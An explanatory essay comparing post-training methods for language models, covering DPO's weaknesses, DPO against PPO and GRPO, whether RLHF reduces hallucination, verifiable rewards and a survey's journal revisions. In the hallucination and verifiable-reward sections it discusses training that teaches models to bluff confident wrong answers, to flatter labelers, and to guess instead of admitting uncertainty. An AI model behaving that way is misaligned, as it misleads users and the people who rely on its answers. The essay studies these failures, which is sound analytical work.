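The arXiv survey reports two weaknesses of DPO. The first is that it may struggle to balance learning from good answers with learning from bad ones. If the log-ratios in the worked example were $-1$ and $-6$ instead of $+2$ and $-3$, the difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, but the preferred list would be only 37% as likely as before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which people may never have judged.

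The second weakness is dependence on the reference model, since a weak one can hurt the result. RLHF has the same dependence, because the reference model appears in the formula for $\pi^*$ whichever method developers use to approximate it.

The survey lists variants meant to improve on DPO, including KTO, which handles good and bad answers separately, and SimPO, which drops the reference model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested DPO and 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. No variant did significantly better than DPO at grade-school mathematics, and SimPO did significantly worse. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored highest of the methods Li tried, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Part of that reversal came from how neatly the models formatted their answers. The choice of variant alone is therefore a poor guide to how well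 a model will perform.

### DPO against reinforcement learning in practice

Rafailov and colleagues' own experiments favoured DPO over PPO. In summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. The same models' rates on news articles were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly chose DPO's in 58% of cases.

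The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baseline wasn't always strong. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find any setting in which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. The results show that DPO is a serious alternative and much easier to get working, but they don't settle which method is better when experts tune both.

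Later evidence is mixed. In the theory of Shi and colleagues, each method does better in some cases. Li's experiments compare DPO with a variant of GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning alone. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead. Li ran no reinforcement learning on the larger models. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 percentage points of each other. These experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about which method makes a model more considerate or harder to misuse.

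### Does RLHF reduce hallucination?

In section 5.2.5, Zhao and colleagues compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, noting in a footnote that the discussion is somewhat subjective and based mainly on their own opinions and experience. They describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation that "unlocks" abilities the model already has and doesn't add new ones. RLHF lets the model produce its own answers and learn which are better. They add, reasonably, that judging answers is easier than writing them, so labelers can recognise an answer better than any they could have written themselves.

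The authors therefore argue that RLHF reduces hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements. If a demonstration gives the exact date of a battle the model hasn't learned about, imitating it teaches the model to produce exact dates whether or not it has learned them. They cite a talk by John Schulman, who led work on RLHF at OpenAI, for the related worry that a weak model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn to make up answers. RLHF should avoid this problem because it doesn't force the model to copy facts it hasn't learned.

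The first half of the argument is convincing, but the second half depends on labelers noticing false statements. If the model writes both "I don't know" and a confident wrong date, a labeler who can't check the date may well prefer it. RLHF will then teach the same bluffing, this time with the model's own answers. The survey's chapter on hallucination lists alignment training as a possible cause, because of sycophancy. The same chapter describes a remedy that depends largely on labels for truth: researchers collect true and hallucinated answers and train a reward model to tell them apart before applying reinforcement learning.

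Section 5.2.5 cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence but gives no figures. A fall in false statements after RLHF would fit the survey's explanation, but it would fit equally well if labelers gave lower ratings to answers with errors they could see.

One advantage also credited to reinforcement learning in this argument comes from training on the model's own answers. RAFT fine-tunes by imitation, but the model imitates only its own answers, so it isn't trained to reproduce outside facts. DPO contrasts good answers with bad ones, but the answers may come from a different model. A developer worried about hallucination should find out who wrote and checked the training answers before choosing an algorithm.

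### Rewards that a program can check

Section 9.8, added in March 2025, covers reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which generate a long chain of thought before answering. Zhao and colleagues explain that this reasoning is hard to score with a learned reward model, so developers use verifiable rewards instead. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on tests, and assigns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

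They also report a move from PPO to simpler algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), mainly to avoid the cost of the value model. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets $A = 1.73$ and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets $-0.58$ and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This explains the survey's advice to choose problems that are hard but solvable.

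GRPO seems to lose little accuracy compared with PPO. *AgentArk* (2026), a paper on training one model to reproduce the work of several, tested both algorithms with the same reward models. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points, and GRPO needed much less computation.

Checking answers this way avoids the problem of labelers who prefer flattery, but it again gives full marks to the invalid method of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A reward of 1 or 0 also encourages guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess has an expected reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" gets nothing, so this reward discourages the honesty that the survey calls for elsewhere. Deducting a point for a wrong answer would lower the guess's expected reward to $-0.8$.

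According to the survey, the method's main restriction is that it needs problems with definite, short answers. A question such as how to regain enthusiasm for a career has no such answer. Zhao and colleagues are optimistic that a model will apply the reasoning habit to other problems once it has learned it, and they report that training on mathematics improved results in physics and chemistry. But those subjects also have right answers, and better reasoning about them is not evidence of better judgement about harm.

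### What the journal version changes

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues compare methods by where the answers come from and how the model learns from them:

| Method | Source of the answers | How the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | people or other models | imitation |
| Rejection fine-tuning | a fixed set of selected answers | imitation |
| DPO | a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers | contrast within each pair |
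| On-policy distillation | the model itself, during training | imitation of a stronger model's token probabilities |
| PPO and GRPO | the model itself, during training | reinforcement learning |

This is a clear improvement. It separates the two questions that section 5.2.5 combines, and its coverage of rejection fine-tuning includes the idea behind RAFT without using that name. But it is less detailed, since the post-training section no longer covers Stable Alignment, the two reported weaknesses of DPO, or the argument about hallucination.

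The new version also qualifies the earlier claim that imitation unlocks abilities a model already has, while reinforcement learning goes further. It cites research suggesting that training with verifiable rewards mostly steers a model toward successful behaviour it is already capable of, so a weak base model gains little. If so, reinforcement learning also mostly unlocks existing abilities. The arXiv text had emphasised that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without the supervised step, was still improving after 8,000 training steps. The two findings are compatible, since a model can take a long time to learn to use its existing abilities well.

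Two of the additions bear directly on alignment. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. This is tidier than adding the scores together, because extra helpfulness can't offset the harm in a dangerous answer, but developers still have to set the limit. Rubric-based rewards extend automatic scoring to questions without a single right answer by breaking quality into a checklist. For the career prompt, the checklist might cover whether the response gives five ideas, whether they suit someone who can't afford to resign, and whether risky ones come with a warning.

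The journal version also shows that industry developers usually combine these methods. Qwen2.5's developers used supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples, then DPO, then GRPO. The open Olmo 3 models follow the same order, and *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran Olmo 3's stages separately. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, combined those rewards in its final stage with a learned reward model, the central component of RLHF that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.
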